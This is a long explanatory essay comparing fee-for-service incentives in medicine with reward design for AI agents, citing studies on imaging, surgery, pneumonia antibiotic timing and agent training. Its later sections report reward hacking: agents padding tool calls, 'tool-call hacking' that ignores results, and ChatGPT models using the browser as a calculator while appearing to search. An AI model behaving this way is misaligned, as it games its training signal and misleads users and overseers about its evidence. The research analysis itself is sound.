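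Clemens and Gottlieb estimated that the effects on patients' health were small, as one would expect if much of the extra care was of low value. But their estimates were imprecise, and cataract surgery can help a patient without affecting survival. Their study also compares higher fees with lower ones, so it does not show what would happen if Medicare paid the same doctors a salary.

Taiwan made the opposite change, moving some hospital care from fee-for-service to one payment per case. *The Linkages Between Reimbursement and Prevention* (Zwaagstra Salvado, van Elten and van Raaij, 2021) summarizes a study by Cheng and colleagues, who found that hospital stays became 10% shorter with no significant change in patients' health. If that is right, some of the earlier hospital days were unnecessary. But the test for significance was fifty times stricter than usual, so it could have missed a real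 decline in health.

### Doctors who profit from their own scanners

Imaging fees give practices an unusually strong incentive to do more scans, because most of the cost of scanning is fixed. Medicare generally sets its fees to cover the average cost of a service, including a share of the machine's cost. Once a practice has bought the machine, another scan costs it much less than the average, so it keeps most of the fee. MedPAC's *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026) gives advanced imaging as an example of this problem. A fee equal to the cost of one more scan would remove the incentive, but practices could not then recover the price of a scanner.

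Hillman, Joseph and colleagues (1990), in *Frequency and Costs of Diagnostic Imaging in Office Practice*, compared doctors who used their own imaging equipment with doctors who sent patients to a radiologist. They looked at four common complaints, including low back pain and acute respiratory symptoms. For the same complaint, doctors with their own equipment ordered imaging at least four times as often.

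The fee may not explain all of that difference, because doctors who already rely heavily on imaging, or whose patients need more scans, have more reason to buy a machine. The 2012 GAO audit reduced this problem by following the same providers before and after they began to self-refer. Even so, the 67% rise that GAO found may overstate the effect, since some providers may have bought a machine because they expected to order more scans. But it is very unlikely that so many providers came to need more scans just as they acquired a financial interest in them.

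Both studies therefore give good grounds for thinking that the profit raised the number of scans. Neither judged whether individual patients needed them.

### The Cochrane review's verdict

In 2021, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Payment methods for healthcare providers in outpatient healthcare settings*. The review covers 27 studies, 12 of them randomized, and includes a certainty rating for each conclusion.

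| Comparison | Main finding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fees with lower fees | 25% higher child immunization rate | Moderate |
| Fees added to another payment method, compared with that method alone | 37% more services | Low |
| Fee-for-service with salary | More visits by well patients, in one randomized trial | Low |
| Fee-for-service with other methods | Effect on outpatient visits and hospital stays unknown | Very low |

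The review's most certain finding was about immunization, where an increase in volume is usually good. Its only evidence that fee-for-service leads to unnecessary care is one trial of visits by well patients, and the review says only that the result "possibly" implies this. The effect of fee-for-service on patients' health was also uncertain.

This verdict is weaker than many economists might expect, partly because the review left out hospital care and covered only studies published up to March 2019. Low certainty also means that there are few good studies, not that the effect is small.

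Comparisons between whole insurance systems involve far more patients, but they make it harder to isolate the effect of how doctors are paid. MedPAC estimates that private Medicare Advantage plans, which receive a monthly payment for each member, spend 15% to 18% less on medical services than fee-for-service Medicare would have spent on the same people. But the plans often pay their own doctors per service. They can also require approval before a procedure and choose which doctors belong to their networks. The lower spending suggests that plans can provide less care, but it does not measure the effect of changing how doctors are paid.

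### Military surgeons on salary and civilian surgeons on fees

The US military's health system employs salaried surgeons in its own hospitals and pays civilian surgeons per procedure through its insurance plan, TRICARE. *Surgical Low-Value Care Between Fee-For-Service and Salaried Health Care Systems* (Schoenfeld, Holly and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements using 304,908 outpatient joint operations between 2016 and 2023. The study excluded operations for infections, tumors and injuries.

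An operation counted as low-value if it matched one of five descriptions from the medical literature. The most common was partial meniscectomy, which trims torn cartilage in the knee, in patients over 40. The others were rotator cuff repair in the shoulder, wrist arthroscopy and ankle arthroscopy (keyhole surgery) in patients over 40, and acromioplasty, which shaves bone in the shoulder, in patients over 18. Each counted only if the surgeon did nothing else to the joint at the same time.

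By this definition, 20% of the operations in military hospitals were low-value, compared with 35% in civilian ones. The unadjusted odds of a low-value operation (the number of low-value operations divided by the number of others) were 20/80 = 0.25 in military hospitals and 35/65 = 0.54 in civilian ones, a ratio of about 2.15. Schoenfeld and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex, race, military rank and other illnesses, as well as the region and the period, and reported an odds ratio of 1.41.

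If the share in military hospitals is 20%, an odds ratio of 1.41 corresponds to about 26% in civilian ones, so it does not mean that civilian surgeons performed 41% more low-value operations. The adjustment therefore reduces the gap from 15 percentage points to roughly 6. The conversion is approximate because the adjusted analysis left out about a quarter of the records, which were incomplete.

#### How much of the gap could patients explain?

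Much of the original gap probably comes from age. Two surgeons who treat everyone identically and perform only simple knee operations can have different measured rates of low-value care. If half of one surgeon's patients are over 40 and 80% of the other's are, then 50% of the first surgeon's operations and 80% of the second's will count as low-value under the definition. Military hospitals treat many active-duty service members, who tend to be younger. These patients accounted for 45% of the low-value operations in military hospitals and 15% of those in civilian ones.

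Adjusting for age may not fully solve this. The model assumes that the odds rise by about 7% with each year of age, but the definition makes most operations ineligible up to age 40 and eligible immediately afterward. A comparison restricted to patients over 40 would be more convincing.

Active-duty patients also have unusual reasons to choose surgery. An operation with poor long-term prospects may be their only way to stay in the service until retirement. Schoenfeld and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without active-duty patients, analyzing each type of operation separately.

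| Operation (patients not on active duty) | Low-value share, salaried | Low-value share, fee-for-service | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acromioplasty | 16% | 24% | 1.70 |
| Rotator cuff repair | 19% | 33% | 2.03 |
| Partial meniscectomy | 60% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Ankle arthroscopy | 26% | 21% | 0.60 |
| Wrist arthroscopy | 28% | 29% | 0.73 (not statistically significant) |

Overall, about 33% of these operations were low-value under salary and 41% under fee-for-service, an unadjusted gap of 8 percentage points. Fee-for-service was associated with more low-value shoulder surgery, but after adjustment it was associated with less low-value surgery on knees and ankles. A simple financial motive doesn't easily explain this, because meniscectomies, which are knee operations, made up 58% of all the low-value operations in the study. Profits may differ between types of operation, but the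 study has no data on them.

The mix of operations could also affect the overall result, because the main model apparently did not adjust for the type of operation. A meniscectomy was two to three times as likely as a shoulder operation to count as low-value, and meniscectomies made up 39% of the civilian operations in this analysis but 34% of the military ones.

#### How much could institutions explain?

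Military and civilian hospitals differ in more than pay. Between 2016–2019 and 2020–2023, the odds that an operation was low-value fell by 22% in military hospitals and by 7% in civilian ones. The adjusted odds ratio for civilian compared with military hospitals rose from 1.29 to 1.55. Military clinicians were on salary and civilian clinicians on fees throughout, so something else must have widened the gap. Schoenfeld and colleagues suggest that the military's central reorganization and its long campaign against low-value care may have helped. If management can change the ratio this much in a few years, it could also explain some of the gap in 2016–2019.

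Zwaagstra Salvado and colleagues describe a study of preventive care in Canadian practices under four payment methods. After the researchers accounted for the doctors' characteristics and how the practices were organized, the payment method was no longer statistically significant. Smaller patient lists and electronic reminders mattered more.

The military study's design could hide an effect of fees. It measured the share of operations that were low-value, not the number of operations per person. If civilian surgeons operated on twice as many patients but chose them in the same way, the share would not change. An unneeded operation would also drop out of the low-value count if the surgeon added a second billable procedure to it. The study therefore does not measure how fees affect the volume of surgery, and it could understate their effect on waste.

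Schoenfeld and colleagues conclude that moving from fees to salaries "may result in a lower rate" of low-value surgery. The shoulder results support that cautious wording. Two earlier studies of the military system, one on narrowed neck arteries and one on spinal surgery, also found more surgery or more intensive surgery under fee-for-service. But the remaining 6 points combine any effect of pay with the effects of management, local habits and unrecorded differences between patients. Schoenfeld and colleagues had no information on how severe each patient's condition was or why the surgeon chose to operate.

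### Lawsuits, patients and habit

Doctors sometimes order a test mainly to protect themselves if a patient later sues. This could contribute to the gap between military and civilian hospitals, because active-duty patients traditionally could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used that rule to estimate how much care the threat of a lawsuit adds. They found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

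A 5% reduction is large enough to matter, but it covers all hospital care, not just joint surgery. An unneeded operation is also a poor defense against a lawsuit, since the surgery can go wrong. Fear of being sued more plausibly explains extra scans and blood tests.

Patients may also ask for care that is unlikely to help them, especially if somebody else pays for it. MedPAC notes that people use fewer low-value services when they pay part of the cost. They also cut back on some valuable services, which suggests that patients have trouble telling them apart. Patient demand may partly reflect the doctor's incentive, because a patient who asks for a scan may be repeating what a doctor once recommended.

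Habit is harder to measure, but there is indirect evidence for it. Schwartz's dissertation compared 3,137 large provider organizations that treated patients in fee-for-service Medicare. Their use of low-value services differed considerably, and the differences largely persisted over time. Fee-for-service alone cannot explain these differences, because the organizations all faced the same basic payment method. *Analysis of Physician Variation in Provision of Low Value Services* (Schwartz, Jena and colleagues, 2019) found that doctors' recorded characteristics also predicted little of the variation between individual doctors. Habits and local custom may explain some of the variation, but neither study shows this directly.

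The type of insurance may matter little as well. Healthcare Value Hub's *Reducing Low-Value Care* cites a comparison of Medicare and commercially insured patients in which low-value care seemed unrelated to who was paying. This may be because many doctors see both kinds of patient and treat them similarly.

Fees could still have a large effect. If fee-for-service raised low-value care by the same amount everywhere, it would explain none of the variation between organizations but might account for much of the total. Habits may also come from fees, since a doctor who trained in a busy fee-for-service practice may keep ordering the same tests after moving to a salaried job.

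Still, low-value care also occurs without fee-for-service. Salaried surgeons may operate to maintain their skills or keep their allotted time in the operating room, and some believe their results are better than the published evidence suggests. Fixed payments can also create waste. *DRG payment, financial signals, and low-value hospitalizations in China* reports that, in hospitals paid per case, low-value admissions rose from 3.45% of all admissions in 2022 to 6.09% in 2024.

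### What happens after an unneeded test

An unneeded test can lead to further tests and treatment, which researchers call a cascade of care. Cascades often begin with false alarms, which are especially common when doctors test people who are unlikely to be ill.

Suppose doctors test 1,000 people, 1% of whom have a disease. The test detects 90% of the people who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are healthy (its specificity).

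| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Healthy | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result are ill, or about 8%. The test is reasonably accurate, but healthy people so outnumber ill ones that a 10% error rate among the healthy produces 99 false alarms.

The same test is much more useful in a higher-risk group. If 200 of the 1,000 people are ill, perhaps because doctors test only those with symptoms, it gives 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so a positive result is right 69% of the time. This is why lists of low-value care usually specify the type of patient as well as the test. A head scan may be well worth doing after a patient develops weakness on one side, but not for an uncomplicated headache.

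Follow-up can easily cost more than the original test. Suppose the test in the low-risk group costs $60 and each positive result leads to $1,000 of further investigation. Testing everyone costs $60,000 and following up the positive results costs $108,000, of which $99,000 is spent on healthy people. Repeating the test before investigating further would help if its errors were independent, because only about 10 of the 99 healthy people would test positive again. But the errors are often not independent, since a harmless lump that looks suspicious on one scan is likely to look suspicious on the next.

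Follow-up to a real test can cost even more in proportion. Kim and Fendrick cite an earlier study of Medicare Advantage members in which each dollar spent on low-value PSA tests led to $6 of related care. If the same ratio applied to the $97 million that fee-for-service Medicare spent on such tests in 2023, the follow-up would have cost about $580 million. Follow-up can also harm patients, since a biopsy can cause bleeding or infection, and some of the cancers it finds would never have caused symptoms.

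Claims-based estimates leave out most of the later care and harms that can follow a low-value test. MedPAC says its spending totals probably understate the true cost because they include only the low-value services themselves. Adding the rest would be difficult. *Adverse Events and Hospital-Acquired Conditions Associated With Potential Low-Value Care* raises the problem of deciding which later care and harms to attribute to the first test, since some patients would have needed a biopsy anyway.

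A doctor who sees a suspicious test result usually has good reason to investigate it, however the doctor is paid. A follow-up biopsy is then justified by what the doctor knows at the time, even if the first test was not. Fee-for-service can therefore add costs that are hard to detect in insurance claims. The fee encourages one unneeded test, and the appropriate response to its result involves several more services, each with its own fee.

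## What happens when an AI agent earns credit for calling tools or searching?

Health researchers can rarely change how a doctor is paid while holding everything else fixed, but an AI developer can fairly easily train the same model several times on the same questions, changing only the reward. Dariani and colleagues did this with their chemistry agent. When they rewarded it for making the right tool calls without penalizing wrong ones, it made almost six times as many calls as it needed and hardly ever gave an answer.

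### Credit for covering a reference list

The agent answers questions that require several chemistry programs in sequence. To find a compound's molecular weight, for example, it may have to look up the compound's ID number in a database and then pass that number to a second program. Each question has a reference chain, which lists the calls that lead to the answer and their inputs. The chains contain two to six calls, averaging 3.15, and the agent has at most 16 turns.

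Dariani and colleagues computed their rewards by comparing the agent's calls with the reference chain. Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference chain. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × matching calls ÷ (agent's calls + reference calls)

Suppose the reference chain has three calls.

| Attempt | Agent's calls | Matching calls | Recall | Precision | F1 |
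|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One extra call | 4 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| One call missing | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 15 extra calls | 18 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

An agent that makes 18 calls, including the right three, gets the same recall reward as one that makes only those three, but less than a third of the F1 reward.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, separately on each reward. In the results below, precision and recall measure only whether the agent chose the right tools, not whether it gave them the right inputs.

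| | Before training | Recall reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per question | – | 18.33 | 3.06 |
| Recall | 86.2% | 98.3% | 90.0% |
| Precision | 85.1% | 19.7% | 94.3% |
| Calls to a tool already used on that question | – | 49.6% | 1.1% |
| Attempts that ran out of calls without answering | – | 97.0% | 0.0% |

The recall reward raised recall by 12 percentage points, as intended. But the untrained model had answered 54% of the questions correctly, and an agent that finishes only 3% of its attempts cannot get more than 3% right. With the F1 reward, the figure was 60%. The agent averaged 18.33 calls, which is more than the number of turns, so it presumably made several calls in some turns, although it was instructed to make one at a time.

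A recall reward differs slightly from a fixed reward per call, because a call that matches nothing new earns nothing. But the agent can't see the reference chain, so it can't tell when it has covered everything. Another call might match a missing item and can't lower recall, while answering earns nothing because the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Like Ellis and McGuire's doctor who gives no weight to the patient's benefit, the agent has no reason to stop before the limit.

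The F1 reward gives the agent a reason to stop making calls. Under the F1 formula, another call raises expected F1 only if its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. Suppose an agent has made three calls, two of which match calls in a three-call chain. Its F1 is 0.67, so a fourth call is worth making only if its chance of matching the missing item is greater than one in three. Under the recall reward, the fourth call is worth making if it has any chance of matching.

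The same reasoning may explain the repeated tool calls. The recall reward required the inputs to match as well as the tool, so trying a tool again with different inputs could still earn credit. Dariani and colleagues also tested an F1 reward that depended only on which tools the agent had used, not on the inputs or the number of calls. Repeating a call neither raised nor lowered that reward, and only 0.6% of calls were repeats.

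Another version gave half of the credit for reporting the values that the tools returned. It kept the agent to 3.16 calls, but training was less stable than with the other F1 rewards. The scoring program counted only exact matches. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the agent lost credit for many answers that were close enough to be useful.

This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty for extra calls caused the excess, because the model, the questions and the length of training were the same. It is less clear how large the effect would be elsewhere, since the comparison covers one benchmark and one fairly small model, and omits the supervised warm-up that Dariani and colleagues used for their best agent. In that warm-up, the model first learned to imitate worked examples that contained only the necessary calls and ended with an answer. An agent trained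 this way might take longer to start making unnecessary calls under the recall reward.

The remedy also requires a reference chain, which developers usually don't have when they train an agent for open-ended research. Even if they had one, an agent that reached the answer by another valid route would lose credit for every call that departed from the chain.

### Leaving room for exploration

Other developers have added penalties to address the same problem. *DynaSearcher* (2025) rewards an agent for retrieving relevant documents but penalizes redundant searches, because the agent could otherwise focus only on retrieving as many relevant documents as possible. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues trained agents to operate services such as banking, calendars and email, and rewarded them for making the calls in a reference list. They added a penalty that starts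 only when the agent makes more than 1.5 times the number of reference calls, rounded up.

A task with four reference calls therefore has a budget of six. With the weights they used, each call beyond the sixth lowers the reward by 0.0125, while covering a missing reference call adds 0.125. Leaving aside the other parts of the reward, an extra call raises the expected reward if it has more than a 10% chance of covering a reference call the agent missed, which is a considerably more lenient threshold than F1's.

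The penalty's leniency seems to matter. Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model twice, once without the penalty and once with a strict version that penalized every call beyond the reference number.

| Benchmark | Lenient penalty | No penalty | Strict penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Multi-Turn (sequences of tool calls) | **29.0** | 25.0 | 22.4 |
| τ²-bench (customer service conversations) | **28.6** | 28.5 | 25.5 |
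| T-Eval (separate tool-use skills) | 78.2 | 76.5 | **78.6** |

On two of the three benchmarks, the strict penalty led to worse scores than no penalty. An agent that manages someone's email may have to look through the inbox before it knows what to do, and a strict penalty lowers its reward for doing so. The chemistry questions usually state what to compute, which may be why the strict penalty worked well there. Abdelaziz and colleagues report scores but not the number of calls, so their experiment shows that the penalty affected performance but not how many calls it prevented.

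### A bonus for using a tool at all

For the many tasks that have no reference list, a simpler option is to give the agent a bonus whenever it uses a tool and gets the right answer. Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) tested this in *Diversity Over Frequency* on an agent that answers questions about photographs and can zoom in on part of the image. The questions concern three-dimensional layout, such as which of two objects a person is facing, and zooming in helps with only some of them.

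The researchers started with Mini-o3, an existing agent that could zoom in on images and did so in about 20% of its attempts. They then trained four versions of it on 1,200 questions. The first was rewarded only for correct answers, and the second received a bonus if it had also zoomed in at least once. The third was not allowed to zoom. The fourth received no bonus for zooming, but its training included a term that kept its choices from becoming too predictable, so it kept trying different approaches.

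| Training | Attempts that zoomed, by the end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Accuracy on CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Mini-o3) | About 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Answer reward | About 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Answer reward and zoom bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Answer reward, no zooming allowed | 0% | 58.1% | – |
| Answer reward and varied attempts | About 3% | **62.9%** | **78.8%** |

The bonus made the agent zoom in on every question, but accuracy on the main benchmark was only 0.7 percentage points higher than without the bonus. That difference, about 37 of 5,250 questions, may not be a real improvement, because it is smaller than the error rates of the second model used to read the agents' answers. In a check of 128 answers from each version, people disagreed with that model's reading 2.3% of the time without the bonus and 6.25% with it. On CV-Bench-3D, a more general test of depth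 perception, the agent with the bonus did worse than it had before any training.

Kim and colleagues also found that, partway through training, the agent with the bonus took about three times as many close-ups per question as the agent without it. The additional close-ups mostly showed the agent what it had already seen. Its close-ups overlapped one another about as much as the other agent's did, with an average overlap of 0.557 compared with 0.554, on a scale where 1 means identical regions. In one photograph, the agents kept zooming in on a man's upper body when the question asked whether he was facing a baby or a dressing room.

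The agent's written reasoning also became shorter as training with the bonus continued. Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this kind of shift, because the bonus rewards zooming but not thinking about where to zoom. But the experiment does not establish that the shorter reasoning reduced accuracy.

Still, some use of the zoom tool early in training may improve an agent that later works without it. The agent that could never zoom scored 1.1 points below the one that stopped zooming on its own, and encouraging varied attempts helped only when zooming was available.

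The pattern was similar with other bonuses and tools. Kim and colleagues tried a bonus that shrinks as tool use approaches a target rate, but use still climbed to nearly 100% within 20 training steps. They also trained an agent to use a larger set of tools, including object detection and text recognition, to answer questions about medical scans. With a bonus, the agent used tools almost all the time and reached 47.2% accuracy, compared with 46.3% without the bonus and 48.8% with varied attempts.

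### Why easy questions attract needless calls

Giving the bonus only for correct answers prevents the agent from accumulating reward through tool calls while failing at its task, as the chemistry agent did. But the agent can still earn the bonus for a tool call that didn't help it reach the correct answer.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, or 1.1 if the agent made at least one tool call. The table shows the expected reward when the call doesn't change the agent's chance of success.

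| Chance of a correct answer | Reward without a call | Reward with one useless call | Gain from the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.980 | 1.078 | 0.098 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.060 |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.220 | 0.020 |

The agent gains the most from a useless call on the easiest questions, where it is most likely to collect the bonus. A second call adds nothing to the bonus, so this reward encourages the agent to make exactly one needless call on a question it could have answered immediately.

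Group standardization strengthens the incentive because it can magnify even a tiny bonus. At first, about one in five of Mini-o3's attempts used zooming. If five attempts at an easy question all succeed and only one zooms, that attempt has an advantage of +2 and the others have −0.5, so training favors zooming even though it didn't affect the outcome. Once every attempt zooms, all the rewards are equal and training does nothing to reduce the habit.

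A developer can also make the opposite mistake and reward an agent for not using tools. *S1-VL* (2026), a paper on a model that reasons about scientific images, describes an initial reward that gave a perfect tool-use score to attempts without any tool calls. The model stopped using tools entirely. In the revised reward, an attempt with no calls scores zero for tool use, one call earns the full score, and further calls earn less. Using any tool also earns a separate bonus. These changes kept the model from abandoning tools, but they also reward one call on every question, even those that need none.

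When each call earns its own bonus, an agent has an incentive to keep making calls after the first. Nong and colleagues reward their search agent for up to 30 calls if its answer earns credit, so on an easy question it can increase its reward with many searches that find nothing new. They subtract 0.05 for each repetition of content they detect. That is much more than the 0.0045 a call can earn, so it should discourage the crudest padding. A reworded search that returns the same pages might escape the penalty.

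The trained agent averaged 54.9 calls per question in tests, but these can't all be attributed to the bonus. Nong and colleagues never trained a version without it, and calls after the 30th earn nothing. They trained another version with the same bonus that kept every search result in view instead of only the latest five. It averaged 29.5 calls and was less accurate on all three benchmarks, scoring 49.6% compared with 59.8% on one of them. The first agent probably did better because old results didn't clutter its working text, so a high number of calls isn't enough to establish waste.

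### Calls that do not inform the answer

An agent can also make a reasonable number of calls and ignore the results. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this tool-call hacking. The agent earns a high reward by making properly formatted calls and giving correct answers, but its reasoning does not depend on the results. This can happen because a language model can often produce the answer from its training or by guessing, and a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the agent used the results.

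The first of two symptoms that Ma and colleagues describe is overuse of a single tool. When they retrained DeepResearcher, an existing research agent, with an additional source of information, it sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens pages, or about one page for every 30 searches. Search results contain little more than titles and short extracts, so the agent rarely read the documents it found. The imbalance is suspicious, but the extracts may be enough for some questions.

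The second symptom, which is more direct evidence, appeared when Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content" but kept its format. DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it was searching for. Ma and colleagues give one example and write that they saw the same behavior consistently, but they don't report how often.

Ma and colleagues attribute both symptoms to training that rewards calling tools more than using what the tools return. But the reward they describe for DeepResearcher is based on the format of the attempt and the correctness of the answer, with no credit for individual calls. An agent can therefore develop empty calls even when it isn't directly rewarded for making them.

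#### Rewarding the use of evidence

Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, requires the agent to state after each tool call whether the result was helpful and, if so, which documents it is relying on. The agent's reward is the average of three scores:

- **Citation.** Each statement earns +1 if it has the right format, is consistent and cites documents that the tool really returned, and −1 otherwise. The score is the average over the attempt, so making more calls does not raise it.
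- **Sensitivity to evidence.** The training program picks one step and tampers with the evidence. If the agent had called the result helpful, the program replaces the cited documents with unrelated text and measures how far the agent's probability of saying "helpful" falls. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 earns 0.6, and no change earns nothing. If the agent had called the result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
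- **The answer.** Early in training, most of this score depends on whether the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts toward whether the answer is correct.

The sensitivity score is the most interesting of the three because it directly tests whether the evidence affects the agent's judgment. An agent can learn to add citations to an answer it has already chosen, but it is harder to fake a change in judgment when the cited documents are removed. However, the test covers only the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer.

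Ma and colleagues compared the Proof-of-Use agent with the retrained DeepResearcher on seven sets of questions. A language model judged 4 to 11 percentage points more of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct. Its advantage in word overlap with the reference answers was smaller, at 0.6 to 7.6 points. The Proof-of-Use agent also divided its calls more evenly among the tools and recognized the blanked search result as useless.

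The Proof-of-Use agent was also less affected by an irrelevant tool. On a set of biomedical questions, adding one reduced its score from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

The rewards may not explain all of the improvement. The Proof-of-Use agent learned to imitate worked examples from GPT-5, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. Imitation alone produced a much weaker agent than DeepResearcher, so it can't explain the whole difference, but it may have made the later training more effective. Removing the score for supporting evidence made training unstable, which suggests that at least this part of the reward mattered.

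Proof-of-Use gives an agent a reason to read what it finds, but it still encourages at least one search on questions the agent could answer from memory. An agent that answers correctly without any tool call gets no credit for citations or supporting evidence, so its total reward is at most about a third of a point. If it searches first and makes a valid statement about the result, the citation score adds another third of a point. An honest statement that the search was unhelpful can also earn that credit.

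### Calculator hacking in ChatGPT

The experiments so far used small research models, but there is a related example from a widely used product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of OpenAI's models used their web browser as a calculator while behaving as though they had searched. The paper calls this "calculator hacking" and describes it as a new form of reward hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1.

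The behavior was rare. An automated grader found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses after GPT-5.2's release, and in 35.2 of every 100,000 for GPT-5.4. These figures cover the "Thinking" versions of the models in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and exclude business accounts and conversations with attached files.

Williams and colleagues had tried to predict the GPT-5.4 rate in advance. They took real conversations with GPT-5.2, had GPT-5.4 write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. They forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate. This was their largest error for any type of misbehavior, and they think most of it came from differences between the simulation and the real product. A developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the problem to become rarer, but it became three times as common.

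A browser call of this kind may return the right number, so it isn't always unnecessary. But a user may believe the model has checked a source when it has only done arithmetic. Like tool-call hacking, the call looks like evidence-gathering but isn't. Williams and colleagues do not describe the reward behind the behavior, so there is no basis for saying that OpenAI rewarded its models for using the browser, or that such a reward would explain the increase between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

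## What happens when each reasoning step or check earns credit?

A developer can also reward steps that use no tool, such as a line of reasoning or a check on finished work. In a close parallel from medicine, US hospitals began reporting a quality measure in 2004 that credited them for each pneumonia patient who received antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The timing was easy to measure, but to meet the deadline, doctors often had to give antibiotics before they knew whether the patient had pneumonia.

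### Antibiotics within four hours

Medicare and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, both adopted the four-hour measure, which replaced an earlier goal of eight hours. *CMS metric may prompt excessive antibiotic use* (O'Reilly, 2008) cites a study in which elderly pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they received antibiotics within four hours, but adds that no randomized trial had tested earlier treatment. Medicare penalized hospitals for failing to report their scores, not for scoring badly (Chassin, Loeb and colleagues, 2010, *Accountability Measures*). Some insurers, however, tied hospitals' incentive pay to the measure (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007, *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*).

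A hospital's score was the share of patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who got their first antibiotic dose on time (*Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia*, 2009). A late dose lowered the score, but giving antibiotics to a patient who turned out to have heart failure didn't, because that patient wasn't counted. The chemistry agent's recall reward had the same gap, since an extra call couldn't lower it.

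The deadline often came before doctors had a firm diagnosis. In a study reported by HealthDay, 22% of patients had unusual signs that could reasonably have delayed treatment, and about two-thirds of them still received antibiotics within four hours.

Two studies compared pneumonia admissions at a single hospital before and after the change. Jack McCue and colleagues studied 255 patients before the change and 293 after it at a Baltimore hospital (NEJM Clinician). Kanwar and colleagues compared the first halves of 2003 and 2005.

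| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| McCue: diagnosis correct at admission | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| McCue: diagnosis correct at discharge | 62.0% | 53.9% |
| Kanwar: antibiotics within four hours | 53.8% | 65.8% |
| Kanwar: final diagnosis was pneumonia | 75.9% | 58.9% |
| Kanwar: average antibiotic use per patient | 1.39 | 1.66 |

In the Kanwar study, admissions for pneumonia rose from 199 to 319. Judging by the percentages, about 83 of the 120 additional patients did not have pneumonia. Deaths did not change significantly, but needless antibiotics have other risks. O'Reilly cites a study that linked overuse under the measure to a severe outbreak of *Clostridium difficile*, a gut infection, at a small rural hospital.

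National data showed no such change. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* examined 13,042 emergency visits for respiratory symptoms. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% afterward, and they gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% afterward. If the change at Kanwar's hospital had occurred nationwide, with the same number of true cases, diagnoses would have risen from 10% to about 13%.

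The survey did not check whether the diagnoses were correct, and it could not identify which hospitals had a financial incentive. The paper cites another study of hospitals that did have a direct incentive. In that study, hospitals with higher timing scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure, asthma or chronic lung disease. The measure therefore probably caused needless treatment in some hospitals, perhaps mainly where pay depended on the score, but there is little sign of a nationwide surge.

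Doctors also misdiagnose pneumonia when they have no deadline. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* found that 12.0% of 17,290 patients treated for pneumonia in Michigan had been inappropriately diagnosed.

The first correction, in 2005, let hospitals exclude patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. In 2007 the National Quality Forum, which endorses such measures, extended the limit to six hours because of unintended consequences, and Medicare adopted the change for patients discharged from January 2009 (Poyer, 2008, *Change in Composition of the National Inpatient Hospital Quality Pneumonia Measure Set*). Chassin and colleagues argued that the fundamental flaw remained. A longer limit gives doctors more time to be sure of the diagnosis, but a needless dose still doesn't lower the score. Medicare dropped the six-hour version in its 2012 rule (Quality Reporting Center,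 *IQR Program Rule History*).

### How a process reward model scores steps

The antibiotic measure recorded whether a step happened on time. Process rewards come from a second model, called a process reward model, which learns to judge steps from examples in which each step is labeled.

Those labels are expensive. The best-known collection, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels from human annotators but covers only 12,000 math problems. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. When they labeled 788 steps themselves, they agreed with the majority verdict on 89% and with a single check on 76%.

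Training also needs a rule for combining the step scores into credit. Suppose each correct step scores 1, each wrong step scores 0, and a model can write the same correct work in three steps or nine.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct steps | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 9 correct steps | 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 correct steps and 1 wrong | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 9 correct steps and 1 wrong | 9 | 0.90 | 0 |

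If the reward is the sum of the step scores, the longer solution earns three times as much for the same work, and a flawed nine-step solution earns more than a flawless three-step one. Another correct step always adds to the reward, so there is no best number of steps.

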